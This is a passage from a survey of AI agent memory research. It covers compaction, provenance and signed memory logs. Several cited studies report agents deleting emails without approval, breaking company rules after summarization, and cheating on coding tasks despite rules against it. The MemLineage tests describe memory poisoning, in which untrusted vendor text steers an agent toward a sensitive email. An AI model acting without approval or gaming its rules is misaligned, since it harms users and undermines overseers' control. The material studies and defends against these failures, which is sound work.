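A single rewrite can turn an uncertain remark into a firm one. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations. In the test sessions, someone mentioned early on that their colleague Alice was an administrator. Alice later lost that role, but no message reported it. Both products stored an unqualified statement that Alice had been promoted. An agent relying on that statement granted 69% of access requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the session included the correction, both products updated the fact and the agent granted none.

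The products had no way to detect a change that nobody mentioned, but the wording they stored was a problem because it gave the agent no reason to check. When Kwon put different wordings directly into the prompt, all five models tested granted 81% of requests if Alice's clearance "is admin", and between 0% and 40% if she was "probably" an admin. A store that kept each message verbatim preserved the tentative wording.

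### Losses that the support test does not detect

A memory that omits information from its source can pass DerivAudit's test and still mislead. "I am working at Corvida" suggests a job that may be temporary, while "The user works at Corvida" suggests a settled one. The second is true whenever the first is, so the memory passes. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave three models matched pairs of such statements. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left the matching "works" alone. In no pair did it change only "works" to "is working".

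The same thing happened in released software, including Zep's Graphiti, which flattened 47 of the 95 such statements it stored. Zep's dates don't make up for this, because they don't show whether the user presented the job as temporary.

The effect of this difference depends on the model that reads the note. GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap, several others showed none, and one showed the reverse. Panthi and colleagues recommend storing the user's own words, which would help an auditor whichever model reads them.

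Leaving out an instruction can do more harm than leaving out a nuance. When a session outgrows the context window, software commonly has a model summarize the conversation and then replaces the conversation with the summary, which is called compaction. The agent continues the same session with a derived text instead of the source, as it would when reading an old memory. Every sentence in the summary may be true even if it omits a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company".

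Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with seven models over 1,323 episodes, 189 for each of seven conditions. In each episode, the agent received a rule, did some ordinary work, and then received a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one ordinary summary, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

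The rule's absence from the summary accounts for most of this. Agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke 38% of the rules it left out. These figures include some episodes in which text was planted to get the rule removed. In a more direct comparison, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

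An investigator should therefore find out which model wrote the summary as well as which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 appeared entirely reliable in the main test, where it wrote its own summaries. When it used DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of a smaller set of episodes. DeepSeek's violation rate fell from 93% to 13% when it used GLM-5.1's summaries. Here too, violations increased with repetition, rising from 0% to 78% over four rounds of summarizing.

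The 30% is not a general rate for deployed agents, partly because Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries. With a limit of 300 words, the violation rate was only 7%. Most of the effect also came from company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit. Violations of these rose by 50 points, compared with 6 for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's personal data.

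In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before summarizing, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Across their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such side instructions on average. A small model that read only the user's messages and kept a separate list of instructions retained over 90%.

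Results were more mixed for coding agents built on stronger models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary lost about one of the three rules, and about two were gone by the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7 of the three. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. They lost 6% of requests about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

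A rule's absence from a summary also doesn't prove that losing it caused a violation. In the programming task, the agents that cheated had begun before the first summary, while all three rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might lead to the omission, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it. An auditor who finds a rule missing from a summary should therefore check whether the first violation in the transcript came before the summary.

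## Eywa and Memory of Memory: keeping the evidence and deriving the beliefs

Rewriting can drop or distort facts, so some designs keep the unaltered messages as the lasting record and use software to derive the agent's current beliefs from them. A belief here is a derived memory record, such as "Halden wants invoices in euros". Graphiti partly follows this approach by storing episodes verbatim, while Eywa and Memory of Memory make it their central principle.

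### Eywa: facts checked against stored evidence

Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a memory system that handles each new message in five steps:

1. Eywa saves the message as evidence, with its speaker, time and session, and never edits it afterward.
2. Pattern-matching code marks details such as dates, amounts, names and corrections.
3. A language model proposes facts.
4. Code checks each proposed fact against the evidence.
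5. Eywa stores the facts that pass, each with a link to its evidence, and rejects the others or marks them for repair.

A fact must pass four checks. It must share enough wording with its source, any exact values must match those in the source, its subject must appear in the source or among known names, and it must keep any negation or uncertainty from the source. If the designer mentions a fee of €500 and the model writes €5,000, the check on exact values rejects the fact. "Halden wants euros" should fail if the message was "Halden may switch to euros", provided the code recognizes "may" as uncertain.

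In an audit of this process, the checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because they shared too little wording with their evidence or contained invented values. About two thirds of the 132 contained no exact value, so they depended on the looser checks. "Halden asked for euros because of its new accounting system" shares nearly all its words with two true messages, and would probably pass even if nobody had said that one led to the other. Joshi doesn't report how many of the 121 accepted facts followed from their evidence.

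### Repeating a past search

To answer a question, Eywa first classifies it with hand-written rules, which set the weights for searches by meaning, keyword, date and entity. A fact's score is the sum of w / (20 + r) over the searches that found it, where w is the search's weight and r is the fact's rank in that search's results.

Suppose the designer asks how John Smith likes to be contacted, and Eywa weights the meaning search at 1.5 and the keyword search at 2. "John Smith prefers email" ranks second by meaning and first by keyword, for a score of 0.163. "Jane Smith prefers phone calls" ranks first by meaning and second by keyword, for a score of 0.162. Because the question is about John, Eywa multiplies Jane's score by 0.05, which lowers it to 0.008. It then fits the best facts into a limited amount of text and passes that text to the answering model.

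None of this calls a language model, so the same question, store and settings should produce the same text every time. For Marlow's Word invoice, an auditor could return the store to its session 20 state, repeat the search and see why the line about Word files ranked highly. The auditor could also remove the line and see what the agent would have received instead. If a model had planned the search, a different result might be due to chance.

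The accuracy of the rerun depends on how closely the restored store matches the original. Eywa keeps its facts in one main database and its search index as a rebuildable copy. If the index didn't match the database in session 20, a rebuilt index could return a fact that the agent never saw. The traces that Joshi saved for the benchmarks avoid this problem because they contain the exact text and instructions the answering model received. With such a trace, an auditor needs the rerun only to find out why the search chose that text.

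### What the benchmark scores measure

Joshi reports 88.2% accuracy on LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions, each with its own long chat history. The questions test whether a system can recall facts, combine information from several sessions, keep up with changes, reason about dates and decline to answer when the history lacks the answer. GPT-4o extracted the facts, answered the questions and judged the answers. Joshi attributes 39 of the 59 failures to facts that the search missed or dropped, 12 to facts the model never extracted, 7 to answers that needed several memories combined and 1 to the answering model. *MemStrata* (2026) has since reported 95% on LongMemEval's 500 questions.

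Eywa's mean score on BEAM was 81.45%. BEAM breaks the ideal answer to each question into small points, and a judge scores each point 0, 0.5 or 1. Eywa got full marks on 500 of 700 questions. The score may be somewhat inflated, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered the questions and judged the answers, and Joshi had chosen the search weights from diagnostic runs.

Joshi presents BEAM as new but very probably used the existing benchmark of that name, published in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025). Both have the same ten categories, and the existing benchmark's one-million-token part also has 35 conversations and 700 questions, according to *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026). The existing benchmark scores questions about the order of events by comparing sequences. *Wontopos Tablet 2* initially scored them point by point, which raised its overall result by about four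 percentage points. Joshi's description suggests point-by-point scoring too.

Both benchmarks score the answer and not its provenance, so a system gets full credit for a correct answer even if it cites the wrong message or none. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) points out that a model with a large enough context window could pass both without a memory system. BEAM could support a provenance test, because Tavakoli and colleagues recorded which messages contain each answer. A tester could ask a memory system for its sources and compare them with that list.

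### Memory of Memory: what holds now and how it came to hold

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) proposes deciding which values are current as each message arrives, while keeping every value that gets replaced. Its software, P-Mem, has a state cell for each topic, such as Halden's invoice currency, and each cell shows one current value. An append-only provenance ledger behind the cells stores messages, past values and the operations that connect them.

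For each new fact, a language model chooses one of six operations, and code checks that the choice is possible. The table shows five of these operations applied to one cell.

| New message | Operation | Current value | Added to the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden wants euros | Accept | Euros | The value and its source |
| Halden repeats the request | No change | Euros | A second source |
| Halden has switched to dollars | Accept | Dollars | Euros marked as superseded |
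| The message about dollars was a mistake | Revoke | Euros | Dollars marked as revoked |
| A colleague thinks Halden wants pounds | Contest | Euros, contested | Pounds as an alternative |
| Halden confirms pounds | Resolve | Pounds | Euros marked as contradicted |

An agent sending an invoice only needs to read the cell. An auditor checking why the currency went back to euros can follow the ledger from euros to the revoked dollars and the message that revoked them. The sixth operation, reject, replaces a value that was wrong from the start, whereas accept replaces one that has gone out of date. The difference matters in a dispute, because an invoice in euros was correct if Halden changed its mind later, but not if the agent had misunderstood Halden all along.

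P-Mem has to recognize when two differently worded topics are the same, as Cloudflare does with topic keys. On one test stream, the extraction model created 346 cells for 239 topics. P-Mem then looked for similar topic names and had a model compare each pair, which reduced the number of cells to 307. Because duplicate cells remained, some outdated values were still treated as current.

### P-Mem on three benchmarks

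Qin and Lu ran P-Mem and its competitors with a small model, Qwen3-4B, so their LongMemEval-S scores aren't comparable with Eywa's. ALFWorld-Revision uses statements about household objects that move from place to place. FactConsolidation is a long list of facts in which later entries replace earlier ones.

| Test | P-Mem | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S, all 500 questions: correct | 52.6% | HippoRAG-v2, 50.8%; MemoryOS, 45.8% |
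| LongMemEval-S, facts that changed: outdated answers | 10.9% | MemoryOS, 19.4% |
| ALFWorld-Revision, after eight moves: correct | 100% | Search of the original messages, 25.0% |
| ALFWorld-Revision, after a retraction: earlier value recovered | 100% | P-Mem without its old values, 0% |
| FactConsolidation, shortest list, one fact needed: correct | 95% | Search of numbered facts, 94% |
| FactConsolidation, shortest list, several facts needed: correct | 41% | Search of numbered facts, 14% |

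P-Mem searched the original messages to get the LongMemEval-S figures in the table, so they don't measure how well the state cells work. For questions about changed facts, a model also compared the search results and dropped the older of any two that conflicted. When Qin and Lu answered these questions from state cells instead, accuracy was 52.6%, or 61.5% with a larger extraction model. Searching the original messages without dropping any results gave 69.2%. People often mention a change in passing, and the extraction model missed some of these remarks.

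State cells did much better on the other two benchmarks, where short, uniform sentences make facts easy to extract. After eight moves, searching the original messages still found the relevant ones, but the answering model couldn't work out which came last. Numbering the messages raised the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 64.3%. On FactConsolidation, numbering was enough for questions about one fact, and state cells helped mainly when an answer depended on several.

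The retraction test is the most relevant one for auditing. Graphiti kept the earlier value in every case but never recovered it, because it has no operation that reopens an invalidated fact. Deleting the mistaken message in Zep likewise didn't restore the penicillin allergy. A store therefore needs to keep the old value, record what replaced it, and provide a way to restore it.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, found a similar advantage for original messages in ordinary conversation. They compared plain search of the chat history with six systems that derive memories from it. On LongMemEval-S, the best plain search scored 78.0% and the best derived memory 64.0%, but the gap on a shorter version of BEAM was only about two points. They then removed search errors by giving each system the records made from the right messages. Four of the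 six still did substantially worse than the original messages, probably because they had lost needed information when they wrote their memories.

### MemIR: separating quotations from claims

In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of plain-text stores that they call provenance-role collapse, in which records no longer show whether a passage is something a person said, a search aid or a model's inference. An agent can then lose track of who asserted a claim. If Halden's request for Word files and the designer's remark about Marlow's contract both become lines about "client preferences", an agent can't tell which client asked for what.

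The MemIR system stores exact quotations, cues (such as names and dates) and claims separately. Every cue and claim must link to at least one quotation, and only claims can serve as facts in an answer. An auditor can trace a claim to a quotation and find out who said it. The rule doesn't ensure that the quotation supports the claim, and Liu and Zhao found that such links often fail to provide that support.

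MemIR scored 48.3% on the shorter BEAM, ahead of SimpleMem at 40.7%. The comparison didn't include plain search, which scored 56.2% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, though with other models. MemIR also discards any search result that has no claim attached, so it can't use a quotation in its answer if the model extracted nothing from it. Eywa, by contrast, can go back to the original messages for some kinds of question.

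### Recomputing beliefs, and reproducing a past recall

A database view is a table that software computes from other tables, so it doesn't matter whether today's copy is the same one as yesterday's. *MemDerive* (2026) argues that agents should maintain what they derive from memory in much the same way. If beliefs worked like views, it would matter little whether the merged invoice note was M1 or M2, because software could delete the note and rebuild it from the messages. An auditor would need to identify only the messages and the rules used to rebuild it.

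This works for anything that ordinary code computes. P-Mem derives its current values from its ledger by fixed rules. In *L3M* (2026), the model's view is a fixed function of the log, so two logs with the same records give the same view. But extracting facts from messages usually requires a language model, and a new model or prompt can produce different facts.

Qin and Lu had two models extract facts from the same 78 chat histories. The smaller model stored an average of 325 facts per history and the larger one 258. In one history, an amount changed from $350,000 to $400,000 during an aside about owning a home. The larger model recorded both amounts and the smaller one recorded neither. If an auditor used the larger model to rebuild the smaller model's memory, the rebuilt version would contain $400,000, and the agent would appear to have ignored a fact that its original memory never held.

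Such differences can affect answers. In Joshi's tests, Qwen3 32B answered 69.1% of questions correctly from facts it had extracted itself and 79.7% from facts Claude Sonnet 4.6 had extracted from the same conversations.

Reproducing a past recall therefore requires either the derived text or everything needed to derive it again exactly. The model's name and the prompt aren't enough. According to *RegenHarness* (2026), an exact replay of a model's decision requires the original context, the available options, the configuration, the model's outputs and any randomness. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) makes replay repeatable by saving every model or tool response and returning the saved response when the same request recurs. Its strict mode compares the rerun with the original event by event and reports the first difference.

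*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) cautions that "deterministic replay" often has this narrower meaning, in which the model's outputs are already fixed. An auditor should ask whether a replay returns saved outputs, which show what the agent received at the time, or calls the model again, which shows what the system would produce now.

The replay must also exclude information that arrived later, just as *ECHO* (2026) requires when answering questions about the past. For the invoice in session 6, that means leaving out the merged note from session 9. *ChronoMem* (2026) supports this by logging every write and keeping snapshots, from which software can restore the whole memory as it was.

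The identity of derived records therefore still matters. The original messages can settle whether Halden asked for euros, but only the right version of the belief shows what information the agent was given.

### Storage and privacy

Keeping the original messages takes little storage. A history in Qin and Lu's test had about 48 sessions and 106,000 tokens, or roughly 0.4 MB of plain text. The facts that the smaller model extracted from it took up 0.6 MB, and the search index took up 2.8 MB. Other designs expand the text much more. The engine in *Wontopos Tablet 2* turned 74,630 messages into 2.2 million memories.

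Saving the full text of every recall uses storage faster. In one of Joshi's tests, the average recall was 4,257 tokens, so 25 recalls would contain as much text as one of Qin and Lu's histories. A smaller log could save the version identifiers of the recalled facts and their order, as long as the store keeps the text of each version and the software that assembled the recall.

Privacy is harder. Evidence in Eywa is immutable in that nobody edits it, but Joshi requires that users be able to delete it. Joshi hasn't tested whether a deletion reaches every index, log, trace and backup. P-Mem marks a revocation with what it calls a tombstone, but the revoked value stays in the ledger. Qin and Lu acknowledge that this isn't erasure, which would mean deleting the entries, their search vectors and everything derived from them. *LEDGER* (2026) also distinguishes superseded values, which can still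 be used to answer questions about an earlier date, from deleted values, which can't.

Links from beliefs to evidence make thorough deletion easier. If a patient has an intake chat erased, software can find the beliefs that came from it and derive them again from the remaining evidence. Zep doesn't do this for its summaries, so one could still mention a past addiction after the chat is erased. The operator would also have to erase the saved recalls and model outputs that mention the addiction, and nobody could then reproduce what the agent read.

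## Signed records and tracked derivation: MemLineage and MutMem

Eywa and P-Mem never edit a stored message, but that rule applies only to their own software. Someone with access to the database could still change "euros" to "dollars" in an old message, and an auditor would then trace the agent's belief to a forged source. Cryptography can make such an edit detectable, though it can't prevent it. The simplest tools store a hash of each value. MemLineage adds signatures, a shared log and links from each record to the records it came from. MutMem also signs changes to how a store ranks and labels a record whose text stays the same.

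### A stored hash for each value

*Agent Memory Guard* is an open-source tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. It sits between an agent and its memory store. When a program writes a value, the tool stores the value's SHA-256 hash as a baseline. When the agent later reads the value, the tool hashes it again and compares the results. OWASP's package page limits these baselines to values that a developer has marked as immutable, such as a user's identifier, but *Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem*, by project leader Gudur, describes a hash for every entry.

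Suppose a developer marks Halden's currency as immutable, and someone changes "euros" to "dollars" directly in the database. The next read produces a different hash, and the tool reports a mismatch. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* gives a median time of 59 microseconds for the tool's checks in a benchmark of 55 cases.

The mismatch shows that the value is not the one the tool hashed, but not who changed it or when. The tool logs its decisions on reads and writes, but an edit made directly in the database bypasses that log. A snapshot may still contain the old value. The hash also can't show where "euros" came from, so a value that was already wrong when the tool hashed it passes the check if nobody changes it.

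According to Gudur, the tool does keep a rough record of whether an entry came from the user, the agent's reasoning or one of the agent's tools, and assigns them decreasing levels of trust in that order. If the agent reads a web page through a tool and saves a summary, the summary presumably counts as the agent's reasoning and so ranks above the page. Correcting this requires a link from the summary to the page.

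### How one hash covers a whole log

If records are hashed separately, someone can also delete a record together with its hash, and the remaining records will all pass verification. A Merkle log makes such a deletion detectable by combining the hashes of all its records into one, called the root. MemLineage and MutMem both follow the design in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), which was meant to let anyone check which security certificates exist for a website.

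Take four records from the invoice example:

- r1: M1 as the agent first wrote it, with the typo
- r2: M1 after the correction in session 4
- r3: M2, "Client pays within 30 days"
- r4: M1 after the merge in session 9

```
              k
           /     \
         g         h
        / \       / \
       a   b     c   d
       |   |     |   |
      r1  r2    r3  r4
```

Software hashes four records, r1 to r4, to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get g, c and d together to get h, and g and h together to get the root, k. Changing a character in r2 changes b, and therefore g and k. Removing a record or swapping two also changes k. Before hashing, the software puts one marker byte in front of each record and a different one in front of each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

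Suppose Halden has a copy of k, and the designer wants to show that r2 is in the log. The designer sends r2 along with two hashes, a and h. Halden hashes r2 to get b, combines a with b to get g, and combines g with h. If the result equals k, the log contains r2 exactly as the designer sent it, because an altered r2 would lead to a different root. This is called an inclusion proof, and Halden can check it without the text of the other three notes.

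The root k dates from session 9, so this proof doesn't establish that r2 existed when the agent sent the invoice in session 6. Halden needs a root from session 6 or earlier to show that. If the log held only r1 and r2 at that point, its root was g. If the designer had printed g on the invoice, Halden could later combine g with h and compare the result with k. A match would prove that the log has only grown since then, with its first two records unaltered. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof.

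Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) used such a log to record agents' actions, and a proof from a log of 10,000 entries took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. In a plain chain, where each entry contains the hash of the one before, a verifier may have to check every entry.

Zhang also points out that someone with full control of the machine can alter the records and rebuild the tree. The new root won't match the old one, but the mismatch exposes the change only if somebody else kept the old root. The 2013 design relied on people comparing roots to catch a log that showed them different histories. Its replacement, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies no way to make that comparison and therefore tells users to treat each log as a trusted third party. A root also can't restore the records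 if the operator loses the log.

### What a MemLineage entry contains

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses the threat that untrusted text enters an agent's memory in one session and leads to a harmful action in a later one. It lets the agent recall such text but not rely on it for a payment, an email or another sensitive action. Enforcing this rule requires tracking what each record was derived from, which is still unusual. Ding and colleagues found that 153 of the 435 works in their survey dealt with provenance, mostly by logging events rather than tracking derivation.

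In session 17 of the earlier example, the designer's agent saved a new address for Marlow. Suppose it took the address from an online business directory, and stored the directory page as one entry and its own note as another. The note's entry would contain the following:

| Field | Value for Marlow's address |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A label that stays with the entry |
| Content | The text of the note |
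| Writer | The agent |
| Source hash | The SHA-256 hash of the directory page |
| Context hash | The hash of the prompt the model had when it wrote the note |
| Trust level | External |
| Parents | The identifier of the directory page's entry |
| Attribution weights | One number per parent, such as 0.9 |
| Time and random number | When the agent wrote the entry, and a value that makes it unique |
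| Signature | Made with the agent's private key |

The signature covers every other field, so changing the address, removing the parent or relabeling the note as trusted invalidates it. Before signing, the software converts the fields to bytes in a fixed order and format, because a valid signature would fail the check if another program encoded the same entry differently. When the agent retrieves the entry, the software looks up the writer's public key in a registry and drops the entry if the signature doesn't match.

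Each entry also adds a record of its identifier and signature to a Merkle log. The signature depends on all the other fields, so the log's root commits to them too. A deletion adds a tombstone and leaves the original log record in place.

The context hash helps an auditor only if someone has kept the prompt, because the prompt can't be recovered from the hash. The auditor could then hash the saved prompt from session 17 and confirm that it is exactly what the model received.

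### A genuine signature on an unreliable summary

In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, an agent reads a vendor's document and saves a summary. In the next session, it retrieves only the summary and proposes to send an email. A system that checks signatures but not derivation finds a valid signature and no parents, so it labels the summary as trusted and sends the email. MemLineage finds one parent, the vendor's document, so it labels the summary as external and refuses to send the email.

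The signature is genuine in both cases and proves that the holder of a registered key saved exactly these words. As Ouyang and Hou put it, a signature attests to "who signed, not from what the entry was derived". The information here came from the vendor, but without the parent link the signed entry contains no reference to the vendor. The key in this test belonged to the user, so an auditor who relied on the signature would attribute to the user a text that a model had composed from the vendor's document.

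### How distrust passes from a source to a summary

MemLineage has four trust levels: trusted (0), derived from trusted sources (1), derived from untrusted sources (2) and external (3). A higher number means a less safe record. Each link from a parent to a derived record also has an attribution weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the text. A link is strong if its weight is above a threshold, τ. For a record c with parents p, the rule is:

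trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

Suppose τ is 0.30 and the note about Marlow's address has two parents. One is a message from the designer, with trust level 0 and weight 0.8, and the other is the directory page, with trust level 3 and weight 0.9. Both weights are above τ, so the note gets the higher of the two levels, 3. Adding more trusted parents would not change this. If the directory page's weight were 0.2, it would be below τ and would not count, so the note would get level 0.

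Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust can't disappear along a path whose links are all strong. The argument goes one link at a time: an untrusted parent with a strong link is always among the candidates for the highest number, so the record derived from it is at least as untrusted. But the proof assumes accurate weights, and those are hard to get, as in the earlier case of a model that turns forty notes into five lines. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to estimate them:

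- Give every record in the prompt a weight of 1. This misses nothing that the software has listed, but it marks all five lines as untrusted if even one of the forty notes is.
- Ask a second model to score each parent. This is more selective, but the score is a model's opinion.
- Measure how much attention the writing model paid to each parent. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide, and Ouyang and Hou haven't reported results for it.

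If no link is strong, the record counts as trusted. A missing or underestimated link therefore has the same effect as a clean history. An operator can reverse this default so that a record without strong links counts as untrusted, which is safer but makes the agent refuse some legitimate actions.

The weights measure how much a message influenced a note, not whether the message supports it, so a note that overstates a trusted message still counts as trusted. Catching that error requires a test like DerivAudit.

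### Five rewrites and a threshold

A second model's confidence in a parent's influence may fall as rewrites move the text further from its origin. Ouyang and Hou examine this by setting the weight of the link at step K to 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1). The weight falls from 0.9 at the first link to 0.63 at the second and about 0.216 at the fifth. MemLineage compares each link with the threshold separately, so distrust reaches the last record only if the weakest link passes the threshold.

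| Steps from the external source | Weight of the last link | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | External | External | External |
| 2 | 0.630 | External | External | External |
| 3 | 0.441 | External | External | Trusted |
| 5 | 0.216 | External | Trusted | Trusted |

A higher threshold gives weaker protection because fewer links count. At 0.90, even the first step loses the label, because its weight only equals the threshold and must exceed it to count. A threshold of 0.50 works perfectly for single summaries but fails over five steps, so someone who tested only single summaries could end up using it in an agent that rewrites its notes every week. Ouyang and Hou recommend 0.10 for chains of five steps, the highest setting they tested that worked, though by their formula any threshold below 0.216 would work.

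The decay is an illustration and was not measured in a real model. A real scorer's weights might hold steady for ten steps or drop sharply at the second. An operator would have to measure the weights on the agent's own chains before choosing a threshold.

The label jumps abruptly from external to trusted, but the lineage is still there because each entry stores all its parents and their weights, including the low ones. An auditor who suspects that a label was lost can follow the parents back to the external page or reapply the rule with a lower threshold. A low weight is therefore less of a problem for an auditor than for the software that decides, at the time, whether to send the email.

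### Tests and running costs

Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with two simpler configurations in three scripted scenarios. The table shows whether the untrusted text led to the sensitive action.

| Configuration | Text from an unregistered writer | Text saved under an accepted key | Text the agent had rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures and Merkle log | No | Yes | Yes |
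| MemLineage | No | No | No |

Signatures helped only in the scenario where the writer had no accepted key. In the other two, the signature was valid, so checking it changed nothing. The comparison isolates the effect of the parent links well because the rest of the software was unchanged. But each cell comes from a fixed script, and every link had a weight of 1, so the results don't show how MemLineage would perform with estimated weights.

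The tests with live models were small. In a version of the vendor test, GPT-5.3-Codex took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.4-mini took it in 2 of 10 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 did not take it in any configuration. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be well above zero.

Blocking everything would also score perfectly in such tests, so Ouyang and Hou checked legitimate uses too. MemLineage allowed all four of their harmless tasks, two of which used external text to answer a question. They also built 13 cases in which trusted and untrusted information appeared in the same prompt. A rule that refused any action when untrusted text was present completed none of the legitimate actions. A finer rule checked the source of each value in an action, such as the recipient and amount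 of a payment. It blocked the untrusted values in all 13 cases and completed 9 of the intended actions, sometimes by substituting a value from a trusted source. It logs both the rejected source and the substituted one, so an auditor can see the reason for the final payment.

The cryptography adds little delay. Writing an entry took a median of 214 microseconds and verifying one took 82. Checking and labeling eight retrieved entries took 718 microseconds, while a call to a language model typically takes between a tenth of a second and a second. These figures exclude the call to a second model that scores the parents on every write, which would add far more delay than the signatures.

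Inclusion proofs may also become slower than the design requires. Producing one took 16 microseconds in a log of 16 entries and 299 in a log of 256. The time rose more than 18-fold, roughly in line with the number of entries, which suggests that the code rebuilds the tree for every proof. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the taller tree, but the tree only doubled in height, from four levels to eight. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of entries, a log of 10,000 would need about 12 milliseconds per proof.

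### Missing links

Ding and colleagues object that derivation graphs such as MemLineage's assume complete tracking and no loops, even though agents that delegate work to each other can create harmless loops. Giving each version of a record its own entry, as PROV does, removes the loops because a version can derive only from earlier ones.

Incomplete tracking is harder to fix. By default, MemLineage's software records the results of the agent's most recent search as the parents of the next note. If the agent looks up Marlow's contract, then searches for the address and writes a note based on both, the contract may be missing from the note's parents. Developers can instead require the agent to declare each note's parents, but the agent may also leave some out.

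Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that derivation links can be lost when an agent rewrites text. Louck instead proposes fixing what a record may authorize at the time it is written, based on the channel it arrived through.

### MutMem: the same text with a different weight

Two sessions can search the same unchanged records and get different results, because many stores adjust how readily a search returns each record. A content hash doesn't detect this, because the record's text, identifier and source evidence stay the same, even though it may have dropped from first to twentieth in the results.

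*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) makes changes to a record's retrieval weight part of its signed history. The protocol runs in Saidi's memory engine, HOM-AIMOS, where each record has a weight between 0.1 and 3.0. The weight rises when the record proves useful and falls when it proves misleading. Because the weight can't reach zero, a poor record becomes harder to find but stays in the store. The engine never deletes individual records, only the whole database.

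After each outcome, the engine adds up everything reported about the record so far, with +1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one. It then computes:

new weight = old weight × exp(η × tanh(sum))

The function tanh keeps the total between −1 and 1, and η is the learning rate, 0.2 by default. Suppose the note about Halden's euros has a weight of 1.0 and gets its first good outcome when Halden pays an invoice without complaint. The total is 1, and tanh(1) ≈ 0.762. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.152, so the new weight is 1.0 × exp(0.152), or about 1.165. The engine stores it as the whole number 1165 because different programs might round a decimal differently and then compute different hashes.

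A further bad outcome doesn't undo the first one:

| Outcome | Sum | Weight afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1.000 |
| Good | 1 | 1.165 |
| Bad | 0 | 1.165 |
| Bad | −1 | 1.000 |

When the sum is zero, the formula multiplies the weight by 1, so the engine saves the bad outcome but records no weight change. If the bad outcome had come first, the weight would have fallen to 0.859, and a good outcome after it would have left it there. The same two reports can produce different weights depending on their order, and a record with a weight of 1.000 may have no history or three outcomes, so an auditor needs the whole sequence to explain the current weight.

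### How MutMem signs a change

Each change of weight produces two hashes. The first covers the customer, the record's identifier, the old and new weights, and the history entry that authorized the change. The engine signs this hash with a key that belongs to the system, not to any one agent. The second covers the record, the two weights, the same history entry, and the hash of the previous change, so the changes form a chain. The database allows each chain only one first change and each change only one successor.

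Suppose someone edits the history so that the weight rose to 2.000 instead of 1.165. The hash of that change would no longer match, and neither would the link from the next change. The editor could recompute every later hash, but couldn't produce a valid signature without the key. Editing only the current weight wouldn't work either, because the weight would no longer match the end of the chain. Saidi tried four kinds of alteration in an isolated database, and the verifier detected all of them. The database also rejected seven kinds of unauthorized or invalid change.

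A valid chain shows that the engine made the change according to its rules, but not that the outcome was reported correctly. The note's weight rose even if Halden paid the euro invoice only to avoid an argument.

MutMem also signs search results. Each search produces a receipt with a Merkle root over the results in their original order, including each record's identifier, content hash and version. For the disputed invoice, such a receipt could prove that the results in session 6 included a particular version of M1, but the auditor would still need that version's text.

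Saving a weight change in MutMem took a median of 4.9 milliseconds and 966 bytes, not counting database indexes. A million changes would take up nearly a gigabyte. Saidi measured only 20 changes on one machine and didn't time an unsigned version, so it's unclear how much of the time comes from the cryptography. MemLineage's 214 microseconds for a write can't be fairly compared with MutMem's figure, which covers a complete database transaction.

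Saidi built the system, is the sole author of its evaluation, and was the only person to review a sample of 200 answers, after failing to find an outside reviewer. A second paper, *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026), defines the evidence so that outsiders can verify it without access to the database. A search with five results yields 38 separate items to check. Two verifiers, written in different programming languages with no shared code, agreed on all 72 test cases. This is good evidence that the format is unambiguous, but little evidence of how the memory engine performs. *MutMem V2* repeats the first paper's speed and storage figures without new measurements, and acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the empirical findings.

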